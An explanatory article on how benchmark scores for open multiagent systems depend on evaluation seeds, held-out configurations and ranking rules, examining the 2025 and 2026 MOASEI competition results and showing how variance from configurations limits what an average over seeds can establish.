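# Fixed Seeds, Held-Out Configurations and Reproducible Pipelines in Benchmarks for Open Agent Systems

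## Open agent systems and what a benchmark score measures

An open agent system is a group of agents, such as robots or software programs, in which the agents present, the tasks available or the agents' abilities change while the system runs. Much of the research on teams of learning agents assumes a closed system, where the team and its tasks are known from the start and do not change. Researchers compare methods for open systems by running them in a simulator and averaging the scores, and since 2025 the MOASEI competitions have done this with entries from outside teams. A high average may mean that an entry can handle situations it has never met, or it may be due to luck, and telling which requires knowing exactly what varied between runs.

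In a simple firefighting simulation, three firefighters stand in fixed cells on a nine-cell grid, and four cells are on fire at the start. Each firefighter can reach nearby cells and carries a small tank of suppressant (water or chemicals). At every step, each one either works on one fire within reach or waits. A firefighter whose tank runs dry leaves to refill and returns later. Fires spread, lightning starts new ones, and existing ones are put out or burn out. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator of this kind to test a learning method of the same name. The team earned $2^s$ points for putting out a fire of size $s$ and lost the same number if it burned out. Openness was frequent. In one nine-cell setting with lightning, an average run of 100 steps contained about 65 empty tanks and 34 new fires.

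### Agent, task and frame openness

Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, distinguished three kinds of openness. Agent openness is change in which agents are present, as when a firefighter leaves to refill, returns, or breaks down and never comes back. Task openness is change in which tasks exist, as when a fire starts or dies. Type openness is change in what agents can do, as when a firefighter's damaged hose no longer reaches the next cell. Later work mostly calls this third kind frame openness, and the documentation of OASYS's *free-range-zoo*, the simulator package behind MOASEI, treats the two names as equivalent.

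Agent openness and frame openness are easy to confuse because both change the abilities available to the team. OASYS, the joint research project of Eck, Soh and Doshi, distinguishes them by whether the individuals on the team change. It is agent openness when a firefighter with a long hose goes home and one with a short hose takes over, and frame openness when the same firefighter stays on the job but the hose gets shorter.

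Methods that assume fixed sets have two problems. The first is that a trained network has a fixed number of outputs. A standard network has one output for each possible action, so a network trained with two fires has outputs for "wait", "fight fire 1" and "fight fire 2". If a third fire starts, the network has no output for fighting it. Programmers can add spare outputs, but this still limits the number of fires the network can handle.

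The other problem is coordination. A large fire may need all three firefighters, and a plan to attack it together fails when one of them leaves. Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, point out that an agent must work out whether its teammates are present before it can predict what they will do. It may have to guess. Chandrasekaran, Eck, Doshi and Soh (2016), in *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, describe firefighting units that cannot radio that they are leaving.

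In the PLATO tests on a sixteen-cell grid, with no new fires and unlimited suppressant, the learned methods all scored between 11.8 and 12 points. With lightning and refilling added, DICG and DGN, two methods built for fixed sets, averaged 129 and 83. A simple rule, "fight the strongest fire in reach", averaged 161, and PLATO averaged 229. This fits the argument about fixed sets, but MOHITO, which was designed for task openness, scored only 42 in the same setting, so something besides the fixed-set assumption must be lowering some of these scores.

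### The model behind the simulator

Patino, Redder and colleagues (2025), in *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025*, describe each of their simulated worlds as a partially observable stochastic game. In one line of notation, this is

$$G = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \mathcal{Z}, O \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. $R$ determines each agent's reward. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of possible observations, and $O$ determines which observation each agent receives. The game is "stochastic" because $T$ involves chance, and "partially observable" because an agent acts on its observation and may never see the full state.

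That line doesn't mention agents or tasks that come and go, so openness has to enter through the state. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026), a study of another training method, shows one way to do this. It defines the state at step $t$ as a pair $(x^t, K^t)$, where $K^t$ is the set of tasks present and $x^t$ is everything else, and lets the actions available to each agent depend on that state. An agent that is away takes no action and receives no observation. In the firefighting example, the state includes which fires are burning and who is away refilling, while $T$ contains the chances that a fire spreads, that lightning strikes and that a refill succeeds.

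### From one episode to a score

A policy is the fixed rule or trained model that chooses an agent's actions from what the agent has observed. An episode is one run of the simulator from start to end, and it gives one score, usually the total reward.

Besides the policy, that score depends on the configuration and the evaluation seed. The configuration consists of the settings that define the scenario, including the map, the firefighters and fires at the start, the size of the tanks, and the probability that a fire spreads. The evaluation seed is the number that starts the simulator's random number generator, and so fixes the chance events of a test episode. For example, a configuration might set the chance of a new ignition at 0.6 per step, and the seed then determines whether lightning starts a fire at step 12.

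The simulator determines what the configuration fixes and what the seed varies. In the PLATO tests, the configuration fixed the starting fires, and the 50 evaluation seeds varied only what happened afterwards. In the TANDEM tests, the seed also determined the layout of the world. A hundred such seeds test a policy in more varied situations than a hundred replays of one map, but the settings stay the same. Good results on all of them therefore don't show that the policy can handle a higher ignition rate than it met in training.

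Chance also affects training through the network's starting weights, the actions it tries, and the worlds it trains in. The training seed is the number that fixes these. Changing it produces a different policy, even with the same program and computing budget. A hand-written rule such as "fight the strongest fire" is not trained, so it has no training seed.

With these terms a benchmark score is a plain average. For a policy $\pi$, a set of configurations $C$ and $N$ evaluation seeds for each,

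$$\hat{\mu}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|C|\,N} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi; c, i),$$

where $R(\pi; c, i)$ now stands for the score of one episode, on configuration $c$ with seed $i$. Saleh Abadi and colleagues use the same form in *PLATO* to compare saved versions of a network. The hat on $\hat{\mu}$ marks an estimate. What people usually want to know is $\mu(\pi)$, the average over all the configurations and chance events the policy could plausibly face. The benchmark samples a few of each.

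### Four kinds of luck

A policy can score well on an episode through luck, for example when lightning strikes where a firefighter is already standing with a full tank. In the hardest setting of the PLATO tests, on the sixteen-cell grid, the PLATO policies averaged 149 points with a standard deviation of 27 between episodes, so a single episode at 175 would mean very little. On one nine-cell setting, the rule "fight the strongest fire" averaged 24 with a standard deviation of 29, which is larger than the average. Averaging over more seeds reduces the effect of luck on the score.

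**Favorable configurations.** Running more seeds does not correct for a choice of scenarios that happens to suit one policy. The made-up scores below show this problem, and each is assumed to come from so many episodes that the choice of seeds no longer affects it. Policy A spreads the firefighters over small fires, and policy B sends them all to the largest one.

| Configuration | Policy A | Policy B | Higher score |
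|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few new fires, quick refills | 40 | 52 | B |
| 2: many new fires, quick refills | 46 | 38 | A |
| 3: many new fires, slow refills | 34 | 27 | A |
| Average of 1 and 2 | 43 | 45 | B |
| Average of 1 and 3 | 37 | 39.5 | B |
| Average of 2 and 3 | 40 | 32.5 | A |
| Average of all three | 40 | 39 | A |

An organiser who drew configurations 1 and 2 would declare B the winner, and one who drew 2 and 3 would declare A the winner by a wide margin. Averaging all three doesn't resolve this, because it gives them equal weight, which may not match the fires that matter in practice. If half of those fires resemble configuration 1 and a quarter resemble each of the others, B scores higher, 42.25 to 40. Which policy is better therefore depends on the mix of configurations.

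Reversals like this occur in real scores. The PLATO tests included two fixed rules, one that fights the weakest fire in reach and one that fights the strongest. With lightning switched on, the weakest-first rule won 70 to 24 on the nine-cell grid. On the sixteen-cell grid, which also had more firefighters and more fires, the strongest-first rule won 161 to 137. Neither rule involves training, so a lucky training run can't explain the reversal.

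The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. Suppose ten teams enter equally good policies, and chance scatters their measured scores independently around the same true value with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top score will then be about 3 points above the true value on average. The same thing can happen within a single project. For each learned method in the PLATO tests, Saleh Abadi and colleagues picked the three best-scoring saved versions from the second half of training and reported the average over their evaluation episodes. If they used the same episodes to pick the versions and to report the scores, the published averages are somewhat too high. Because they treated all the learned methods this way, the ranking is distorted less than the averages, though selection raises a method's average more when its scores vary more.

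Easy episodes and configurations push a policy's score above its true average. A lucky training run instead produces a better policy than the training method usually does, so the higher score is accurate. Whether this is a problem depends on what the benchmark is supposed to test.

### Testing a policy or testing a training method

A competition that scores one submitted model tests that model. Suppose a team trains five policies with method X, and their true average scores are 30, 31, 32, 33 and 44. A rival team trains five with method Y, and theirs are 35, 36, 36, 37 and 38. If each team submits its best policy, X wins by 44 to 38, and that policy is the better choice for anyone who needs a firefighting policy. But the average for X is 34 and for Y it is 36.4, so a newcomer with time for only one training run would do better with Y. The leaderboard doesn't show this because it has only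 one score per team. A claim that one training method beats another needs several training seeds for each method and the scores of all the resulting policies.

The TANDEM tests are a useful example because the supplement describes the design's limits. Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained one policy per method in each setting, always with seed 42 for the network's random choices, and scored all the policies on the same 100 unseen worlds. They report the comparisons as "conditional on the shared draw" and explain that, with limited computing time, they preferred many test worlds to repeated training. That is a sensible choice for ranking those particular policies.

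A shared seed prevents researchers from picking a favorable seed for each method. The main text's further claim, that no method benefits from its draw, doesn't follow. With the same seed, 42, networks of different shapes still get unrelated starting weights, which may suit one method and hurt another.

The difference matters for one of the study's main findings. TANDEM includes a gate, a component that decides when a policy in training should learn from information it will lack when it acts on its own. In one open wildfire setting, the policy trained with a working gate scored 290.1 and the policy trained with the gate shut scored 272.6, a statistically significant gap over the 100 worlds. In a second setting, where fires spread and started faster, the policy trained with a working gate scored slightly lower, 306.6 against 309.8, and the gap was not significant. The gate may help only at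 some fire rates, or one of the four training runs may have gone unusually well or badly. The 100 worlds give good evidence that the 290.1 policy is better than the 272.6 policy in the first setting, but only training both versions again with other seeds would show whether the gate is the reason.

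## How the MOASEI competitions tested and ranked policies

The Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative (MOASEI) has held two competitions at AAMAS, a yearly research conference on autonomous agents, in Detroit in May 2025 and in Paphos, Cyprus, in May 2026. Teams submit one finished policy for each track they enter, and the organisers run and rank the policies without training them further. The rules and score tables from both competitions are public. Checking the tables against the rules shows that very small differences separated the leading teams in 2025, and that some of the printed totals are misleading.

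### Three simulators

Every track runs on free-range-zoo, which extends PettingZoo, a popular programming interface for teams of learning agents. PettingZoo partly supports agents that come and go but, according to OASYS, has no built-in support for changing tasks or abilities. Free-range-zoo loads a configuration file before an episode and can run many episodes in parallel.

The wildfire track has both agent and task openness, and its simulator works like the firefighting example described earlier. According to free-range-zoo's *Wildfire* page, a fire that nobody fights grows until it burns out at an unpredictable time. The competition scored fires differently from the PLATO tests. Putting out a fire earned 2 to the power of the number of firefighters it needed, while failing to save one lost the team one point regardless of its size, so a fire that needed two firefighters was worth +4 or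 −1. An episode ended as soon as nothing was burning, so a team that put out every fire early missed the points that later fires would have brought.

The cybersecurity track has only agent openness. Three defenders protect a four-node network against three organiser-controlled attackers. Attackers push a node towards being fully exploited, and a defender at that node can patch it. Agents on either side can temporarily lose their connection, according to free-range-zoo's *Cybersecurity* page. Defenders learn the state of the nodes only by using a step to monitor them. At every step, each node yields between −8 and 4 points, depending on its state, and the simulator multiplies this by the node's number of outgoing links, according to MOASEI's 2026 FAQ.

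The ride-sharing track has only task openness. Drivers on a grid accept passengers, pick them up and drop them off. The fare for a trip is usually the distance between its start and destination, and there are penalties when passengers wait too long. free-range-zoo's *Rideshare* page adds that drivers can't see who is in another driver's car.

A seed controls different things in different tracks. In the 2025 wildfire and cybersecurity tracks, it changed only the chance events after the start, as in the PLATO tests. Ride-sharing has no such events, and restarting a file replays the same passengers. MOASEI's 2025 documentation therefore provided 20 files for each ride-sharing configuration, one per seed, with fares, destinations and arrival times that differed between files.

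### The 2025 pipeline

The organisers published three configurations per track on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Entrants could practise on as many episodes as they liked by changing the seed. By 18 April 2025, each team had to submit its agent's source code, training code and trained weights, along with a script to load and run the agent.

The rules on MOASEI's 2025 website allowed any method, including planners and hand-written rules, but agents could not send each other messages and had limited time for each decision. The organisers ran the entries on their own machines. They said beforehand that they lacked the computing capacity for heavy retraining, so the training code played no part in the ranking, though it would let others repeat the training later with different seeds.

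The organisers then ran the entries through an automated pipeline with fixed evaluation seeds. Patino and colleagues report 256 runs per policy "across three held-out evaluation configurations". This more likely means 256 runs on each configuration than 256 in total, since 256 isn't divisible by three. In either case, the runs give strong evidence of how a policy performs on those three configurations but little evidence of how it would perform on others.

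Patino and colleagues compared pairs of policies with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores by size. Suppose policy A beats policy B by 2, 3 and 5 points on three seeds and loses by 1 point on a fourth. The loss gets rank 1 and the wins get ranks 2, 3 and 4, so the ranks add up to 9 for the wins and 1 for the loss. If the policies were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour B as A, so all 16 possible patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely. Four of them are at least this lopsided in either direction, which gives p = 4/16 = 0.25. They called a difference significant when p was below 0.05.

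### Which configurations counted

The competition's own documents disagree about what went into the ranking.

| 2025 source | Configurations scored | How entries were ranked |
|---|---|---|
| MOASEI website | The public ones plus 2–3 held-out ones | Points for each performance measure in each scenario |
| MOASEI documentation | Public and held-out ones | Points for each configuration |
| Patino and colleagues | Three held-out ones | Average reward, with no points published |

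A charitable reading can reconcile the website and the documentation, but the technical report by Patino and colleagues gives no scores for public configurations. The competition's main question concerns the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a policy's score on training configurations and its score on held-out ones. The gap cannot be calculated from the report's scores alone.

It is also unclear whether the configurations in the results tables were held out. The tables label them WS1 to WS3 for wildfire and CS1 to CS3 for cybersecurity, and the website describes configurations with the same labels. WS1 begins with two medium fires and new ones start slowly, WS2 has the same two fires but new ones start fast, and WS3 begins with four medium fires and no firefighters present. The website does not mark these configurations as public or held out. But it lists them in the same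 format alongside three ride-sharing configurations, DR1 to DR3, which the documentation names as files that entrants could download. This suggests that all nine were public.

The scores fit the website's descriptions well. An idle wildfire team earns nothing and loses one point for each fire that burns out. The idle baseline policy averaged −2.54 on WS1, −4.20 on WS2 and −6.00 on WS3, the order expected from the descriptions. The cybersecurity scores fit even better. According to the website, CS1 is a fully connected network, CS2 is a star and CS3 is a line. With four nodes, CS1 has six links and the other two have three each. A node's reward is multiplied by the number of links, so scores on CS1 should be about double the others. The one submitted policy scored 744 on CS1 and 386 on each of the other two.

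So the labels in the tables probably refer to the scenarios on the website, or to close variants of them. The organisers may have tested on public configurations and mistakenly called them held out, built new variants (with different fire-spread rates, for example) and kept the old labels, or added the descriptions to the website after the submission deadline. The published record doesn't show which. If the configurations were public before the deadline, entrants could have trained on them, and only the seeds would have been new at test time. The 2025 scores would then measure how well policies coped with new chance events in familiar scenarios, which is a much easier test than the one Patino and colleagues describe.

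### The 2025 results

Eleven teams registered and four submitted, three for wildfire, one for cybersecurity and none for ride-sharing. In the wildfire track, the University of Tehran used a convolutional network, which reads the grid like an image, and Markov Mayhem used a graph network, which represents firefighters and fires as linked points. BIT Student used a large language model to rewrite a simple policy repeatedly based on its past scores. The organisers also ran four baseline policies: one that stayed idle, one that acted randomly, and two that followed fixed rules, fighting either the smallest or the largest fire.

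| Policy | WS1 | WS2 | WS3 | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tehran | 5.27 ± 0.16 | 6.53 ± 0.25 | −0.39 ± 0.21 | 11.41 ± 0.63 |
| Markov Mayhem | 5.18 ± 0.16 | 6.48 ± 0.23 | −0.30 ± 0.22 | 11.36 ± 0.61 |
| Smallest fire (baseline) | 5.23 ± 0.16 | 6.46 ± 0.23 | −0.34 ± 0.18 | 11.35 ± 0.57 |
| BIT Student | 3.75 ± 0.09 | 3.97 ± 0.18 | crash | 7.71 ± 0.27 |
| Largest fire (baseline) | 4.52 ± 0.18 | 3.26 ± 0.22 | −2.80 ± 0.17 | 4.98 ± 0.57 |
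| Random (baseline) | −1.23 ± 0.15 | −2.38 ± 0.17 | −4.27 ± 0.12 | −7.88 ± 0.44 |
| Idle (baseline) | −2.54 ± 0.05 | −4.20 ± 0.06 | −6.00 ± 0.00 | −12.73 ± 0.12 |

Patino and colleagues recognised both Tehran and Markov Mayhem as winners. They found no significant difference between the two, or between either of them and the rule "fight the smallest fire". The trained policies chose to fight in 63.0% and 63.6% of their actions, compared with 63.1% for the rule. The policies may have learned something very close to the rule, but similar rates don't prove that they picked the same fires.

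Patino and colleagues interpret these results more generously, crediting teams that used graph networks with "high adaptability to agent dropout and dynamic tasks". Both networks clearly beat random play and the largest-fire rule, so they learned something useful. But a one-line rule that involves no training did equally well on all three configurations, so it is hard to argue from these scores that either network adapts to openness in a way that this rule does not.

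Zana Cyber won the cybersecurity track as the only entrant. It ranked its options with a weighted score. The policy totalled 1516, against 1374 for the best baseline, a rule that patches the least exploited node, and 1194 for a second rule that patches the most exploited node. Zana Cyber monitored more than twice as often as either rule (7.9% of actions against 2.8%) and patched less often (3.9% against 6.6% and 6.7%). Patino and colleagues suggest that better information made its patches more effective, which is plausible, but they also report that its lead over the two rules was not statistically significant.

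### The error bars on the totals

Patino and colleagues don't define the ± in the 2025 tables, but it is most likely a standard error, which is roughly how far an average over 256 runs tends to fall from the true average on a given configuration. The idle wildfire policy averages −2.54 ± 0.05. Its score in each run is minus the number of fires that burned out, and whole numbers with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.50. That ±0.05 is far too small to be a standard deviation, and slightly too small to be a 95% confidence interval from 256 runs, which would be at least ±0.06.

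The ± on each total is the plain sum of the three to its left. For the smallest-fire rule, 0.16 + 0.23 + 0.18 = 0.57. This would be correct only if the three errors always moved together, so that a lucky set of runs on WS1 came with equally lucky sets on WS2 and WS3. Independent errors partly cancel, and the right combination is the root of the sum of squares:

$$\sqrt{0.16^2 + 0.23^2 + 0.18^2} \approx 0.33.$$

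The mistake makes the totals look less certain than they are. It doesn't change the conclusion for wildfire, where Tehran's lead of 0.06 over the smallest-fire rule is tiny relative to either error. It matters more in cybersecurity. The ranges for Zana Cyber and the best baseline overlap under the printed errors of ±85 and ±88, but not under the correctly combined errors of about ±52 and ±54. The gap of 142 points is then about 1.9 times its standard error of 75, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Zana Cyber also led on each of the three configurations. It may well be the better policy, but showing that would take a more sensitive test, such as comparing the scores seed by seed.

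Zana Cyber scored 386 on CS2 and the other rule, "patch the most exploited node", scored 241, with standard errors of 22 and 25. The gap is more than four standard errors, so it is puzzling that Patino and colleagues describe the difference as not significant. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so a few extreme runs could in principle separate the averages without affecting the test much. That would still be surprising, and their statement may be too broad.

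### Points for places

According to MOASEI's documentation, the entry in $k$th place on a configuration receives

$$n - (k - 1)$$

points, where $n$ is the number of entries in the track. The team with the most points wins. MOASEI's 2026 documentation repeats the rule unchanged. Patino and colleagues published no points for 2025, but anyone can work them out from the wildfire rewards. There were three entries, so first place was worth 3 points, second 2 and third 1. This calculation puts the crashed policy last on WS3.

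| Configuration | University of Tehran | Markov Mayhem | BIT Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| WS1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| WS2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| WS3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Tehran comes first with 8 points. It beat Markov Mayhem by 0.09 on WS1 and by 0.05 on WS2, and lost to it by 0.09 on WS3. Each margin is smaller than the standard error of either score. If Markov Mayhem had scored 0.10 higher on WS1, it would have won the track 8 to 7. Two teams that take the top two places on all three configurations can't tie under this rule, because one of them has to win at least two. If their policies were equally good, luck would decide which team ranked first. The organisers avoided this outcome by naming both teams as winners.

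Awarding points by place also ignores the size of a win. On WS2, Markov Mayhem beat BIT Student by 2.51 and lost to Tehran by 0.05, but each gap is worth one point.

Another weakness is that the order of two teams can depend on who else enters. Suppose two more teams had joined the wildfire track, both scoring between −0.39 and −0.30 on WS3 and finishing below Tehran and Markov Mayhem but above BIT Student on WS1 and WS2. With five entries, first place is worth 5 points. Tehran would have 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 and Markov Mayhem 4 + 4 + 5 = 13, so Markov Mayhem would have won even though neither team played differently.

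The version on the website awards points separately for every performance measure, such as fires put out, fires burned out and the average duration of a fire. This uses more information but can change the order of the teams again. Patino and colleagues found that the number of burnouts didn't correlate with reward, so a team that led on reward would not necessarily lead on burnouts. Combining the measures requires deciding how much each one matters, even if the decision is to give them all the same number of points.

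A competition could keep the points and avoid ranking entries by noise if it let them share a place when the test finds no significant difference between them. Tehran and Markov Mayhem would then have tied on the 2025 wildfire scores. But shared places can conflict, because A may not differ significantly from B, or B from C, even though A is significantly better than C.

### A crash that scored better than finishing

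BIT Student's policy crashed on WS3. Its printed total of 7.71 equals the sum of its other two scores, apart from rounding, so the crash counted as 0. Every policy that finished WS3 scored below 0, and the best, Markov Mayhem, averaged −0.30, so crashing on WS3 added more to a policy's total than finishing it did.

This changes the order of the table. On the two configurations that both completed, the largest-fire rule scored slightly higher than BIT Student, 7.78 to 7.72. BIT Student ranks above the rule in the table, 7.71 to 4.98, only because the rule stayed in the simulation on WS3, lost fires and scored −2.80.

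According to MOASEI's website, the organisers would score a failed run on the tasks it completed before failing. That doesn't help much on a configuration where most scores are negative, because a policy that crashes on its first step has neither put out nor lost any fires, so it also gets 0. The idle policy's score would be a better substitute, since a crashed team does nothing while the fires go on burning. BIT Student would then get −6.00 on WS3 and a total of about 1.7, below the largest-fire rule.

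The organisers may have had partial data from the crashed runs. Patino and colleagues also list how often each policy chose to fight, and for every policy that finished, the printed average is the plain mean of the three configurations. BIT Student's shares were 36.6% on WS1 and 62.8% on WS2, which average 49.7%, but its printed average is 55.0%. That would be the mean of three configurations if its share on WS3 were about 65%. The policy may therefore have fought fires on WS3 for a while before it failed, in which case it should have received a partial score under the website's rule. Or someone may have calculated this one average differently.

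The treatment of crashes would also affect the points. If the organisers had carried the 0 into the ranking, BIT Student would have placed first on WS3, and the points would have been 7 for Tehran, 6 for Markov Mayhem and 5 for BIT Student.

### One entry in 2026

The organisers added a bonus wildfire track to the second competition with frame openness, meaning that firefighters' tanks and reach change as their equipment wears out or improves. Eck (2026) announced the event on 1 March in *Invitation to the Multiagent Decision Making MOASEI'2026 Competition at AAMAS'2026*, with submissions due on 16 April. Eight teams registered and one submitted. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026) report in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* that this team, DLC, entered only the ride-sharing track. No team entered the frame-openness track, so neither competition has tested a submitted policy on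 that kind of change.

DLC's policy is a planner that works out the best set of routes for all the drivers together and recalculates them whenever a new passenger appears. The organisers compared it with several baseline policies, including two first-in, first-out rules and two greedy ones. OASYS explains that under one of the greedy rules, greedy_Tfocus, each driver takes the passenger whose whole trip requires the least driving and finishes that trip before considering another. A variant of this rule, greedy_Tglobal, did best.

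| Policy | Completed trips | Average wait | Average ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| greedy_Tglobal (baseline) | 15.38 ± 1.60 | 25.48 ± 3.64 | 12.14 ± 2.07 |
| greedy_Tfocus (baseline) | 14.54 ± 1.30 | 30.04 ± 3.31 | 12.07 ± 0.99 |
| DLC | 13.62 ± 0.88 | 24.13 ± 4.51 | 34.87 ± 4.04 |
| Better first-in, first-out rule (baseline) | 10.80 ± 0.89 | 39.72 ± 3.64 | 14.21 ± 1.68 |
| Random (baseline) | 7.40 ± 2.30 | 31.28 ± 9.24 | 48.55 ± 10.38 |
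| Idle (baseline) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

This time, Patino and colleagues state that the ± is the sample standard deviation over 213 matched episodes, so it describes how much single episodes vary. Dividing by the square root of 213 gives standard errors of about 0.06 for DLC's completed trips and 0.11 for greedy_Tglobal's. The gap of 1.76 trips between them is about 14 times its standard error, so more seeds would not reverse it on this mix of configurations.

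Patino and colleagues write that DLC completed "nearly as many rides" as the strongest greedy rule, and that its long rides may result from accepting and completing more passengers. This explanation holds when DLC is compared with the first-in, first-out rules, which completed fewer trips, but not with greedy_Tglobal, which completed 13% more trips than DLC with rides about a third as long. DLC's only advantage over greedy_Tglobal in the table is a wait 1.35 steps shorter, and even that may be misleading because the waits appear to cover only completed trips. If so, they exclude passengers still waiting when the episode ends, and DLC may have had more of these because it completed fewer trips.

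The idle policy's row has the same problem as the crash. The policy served nobody, so it has no waiting time, but the table lists its waiting time as zero. Taken literally, the zeros in its row would give it the shortest waits and rides of any policy. Patino and colleagues explain the zeros in the text, but a program that ranked entries on each measure would need a rule for handling them.

The points rule could not rank policies in 2026 because DLC was the only entry. With $n = 1$, DLC received 1 point for first place on each configuration, as any sole entry would have, regardless of its performance. The baselines, including greedy_Tglobal, were not entrants and so could not win. Patino and colleagues acknowledge that one entry can't support broad conclusions about which methods work best, and they call the result a case study.

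The 213 episodes came from six configurations, three that entrants had received for training and three held-out ones. The configurations differed in where the drivers started, how many passengers there were and when the passengers arrived. The main results table pools all six, which can hide the difference that held-out configurations are meant to reveal. A policy that did well on the training configurations and badly on the held-out ones could still have a respectable average.

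The six configurations did not contribute equally either. The 213 episodes don't divide evenly by six, so some configurations must have had more episodes than others. The plain average of DLC's six waiting times is 24.46 steps, against 24.13 in the pooled table, which confirms that the weights were uneven. The weighting matters for DLC because its waits varied much more between configurations than within them. They averaged 16.1 steps on one configuration and 28.1 on another, while the standard deviation between episodes of any single configuration was never above 2.2.

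Patino and colleagues give DLC's results for each configuration, numbered 0 to 5, but do not mark which three were held out. If configurations 0 to 2 were the public ones, DLC completed an average of 13.3 trips on those and 13.9 on the held-out ones, which shows no sign of a drop, but the comparison is meaningless if the numbering follows some other order. In 2025 the organisers announced plans for a public archive of past submissions, and the 2026 report lists baseline code, evaluation seeds and result summaries among the materials still to be published.

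## What an average over seeds and configurations can establish

DLC completed an average of 13.62 trips, with a standard error of 0.06 if all 213 episodes are treated as independent. But the episodes came from only six configurations, and DLC's planner could have done much better or much worse on a seventh. For a claim about ride-sharing configurations in general, the sample size is six, and the standard error is about 0.27.

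The smaller figure comes from counting observations as independent when they are not, a mistake Krishnamachari (2026) calls pseudoreplication in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. In the paper's example, a researcher simulates a million data packets in a single run and reports a tiny standard error. Because the packets all share one network layout and one seed, the researcher has one experiment with a million measurements.

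### Why more seeds stop helping

Suppose an organiser picks $K$ configurations at random from a large population of possible ones and runs $S$ episodes on each, with a new seed every time. The score of episode $s$ on configuration $k$ is

$$y_{ks} = \mu + c_k + e_{ks}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy's average over the whole population, $c_k$ is how far its average on configuration $k$ lies above or below that, and $e_{ks}$ is the luck of one episode. The average of all the scores equals $\mu$, plus the average of $K$ configuration effects, plus the average of $KS$ pieces of luck. Averaging $n$ independent quantities divides their variance by $n$, so

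$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{config}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{KS}.$$

The number of seeds, $S$, appears only in the episode term. Every episode on configuration $k$ contains the same $c_k$, so more seeds improve the estimate of $\mu + c_k$ but can't separate $\mu$ from $c_k$. As $S$ grows, the variance approaches $\sigma^2_{\text{config}}/K$.

The same split applies to language models, with questions in place of configurations and repeated answers in place of seeds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and notes that rerunning a model on the same questions can't reveal or reduce data noise.

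Leaving out the configuration term does more harm as the number of seeds grows, because the error bar shrinks around a value that may be wrong. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated language-model tests in which the prompt wording and the choice of judge affected the score. Confidence intervals that ignored those effects contained the true value less often as the number of test items increased.

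The standard error formula assumes that configurations are chosen at random. Competition organisers usually write theirs by hand and aim for variety, so the standard error is only a rough guide to how much the result would have changed if they had written a different set with the same aim.

### The six configurations of 2026

Patino and colleagues report DLC's average number of completed trips on each configuration: 13.25, 13.08, 13.63, 14.91, 13.50 and 13.33. The variance of these six numbers is 0.438, which gives the standard error directly:

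$$\sqrt{0.438/6} \approx 0.27.$$

Predicting what other designs would achieve requires separate estimates of the two variances. The standard deviation between episodes on a single configuration ranged from 0.29 to 0.80, and averaging the squares gives $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}} \approx 0.428$. With about 35.5 episodes per configuration, variation between episodes accounts for 0.428/35.5 ≈ 0.012 of the 0.438, which leaves $\sigma^2_{\text{config}} \approx 0.426$. Changing the configuration therefore affected DLC's score about as much as changing the seed.

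With those variances, twelve episodes on twelve different configurations would have given the same standard error as the 213 episodes on six. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the general rule as a sliding scale, from counting each configuration as one observation when all its episodes have the same score, to counting each episode as one when episodes on the same configuration are no more alike than episodes on different configurations.

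A 95% confidence interval based on the six configurations runs from about 12.9 to 14.3 trips. With only six values, the multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96. Treating the 213 episodes as if they were independent gives an interval from 13.5 to 13.7.

Six configurations also give a poor estimate of how much configurations vary. Most of the variance of 0.438 comes from the configuration with 14.91 trips, and without it the variance would be about 0.05. That configuration's average and its standard deviation of 0.29 are consistent with 15 trips in about nine out of ten episodes and 14 in the rest. It may have had only 15 passengers, in which case DLC could hardly have done better. Even if configuration averages follow a bell curve, these six are compatible with a standard deviation from about 0.4 to 1.6. The 0.27 is the right kind of standard error for a general claim, but its exact value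 is uncertain.

### Dividing a budget between seeds and configurations

Suppose the organisers can run 1,536 episodes, or 256 for each of six configurations. Given the two variances estimated for DLC, the standard error depends on how they divide the episodes.

| Configurations | Episodes on each | Standard error (trips) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 256 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 128 | 0.19 |
| 48 | 32 | 0.10 |
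| 1,536 | 1 | 0.02 |

Increasing the number of configurations from 3 to 48 cuts the standard error by almost three quarters with no extra simulation. Doubling the number of seeds on 3 configurations would change the error only in the fourth decimal place.

For a fixed number of episodes, the formula always favours more configurations, down to one episode on each. In practice someone has to write and check every configuration. If preparing one costs $a$ and running one episode costs $b$, the total cost is $K(a + bS)$, and the number of seeds that gives the smallest variance for the money is

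$$S = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{config}}}}.$$

DLC's two variances are almost equal, so if a configuration takes as many resources as 100 episodes, it is best to run about 10 episodes on each. Running 256 on each would be best only if a configuration took as many resources as about 65,000 episodes. The 2025 tracks may have had a different ratio of variances, but only an extreme ratio would justify running 256 seeds on three configurations to support a general claim.

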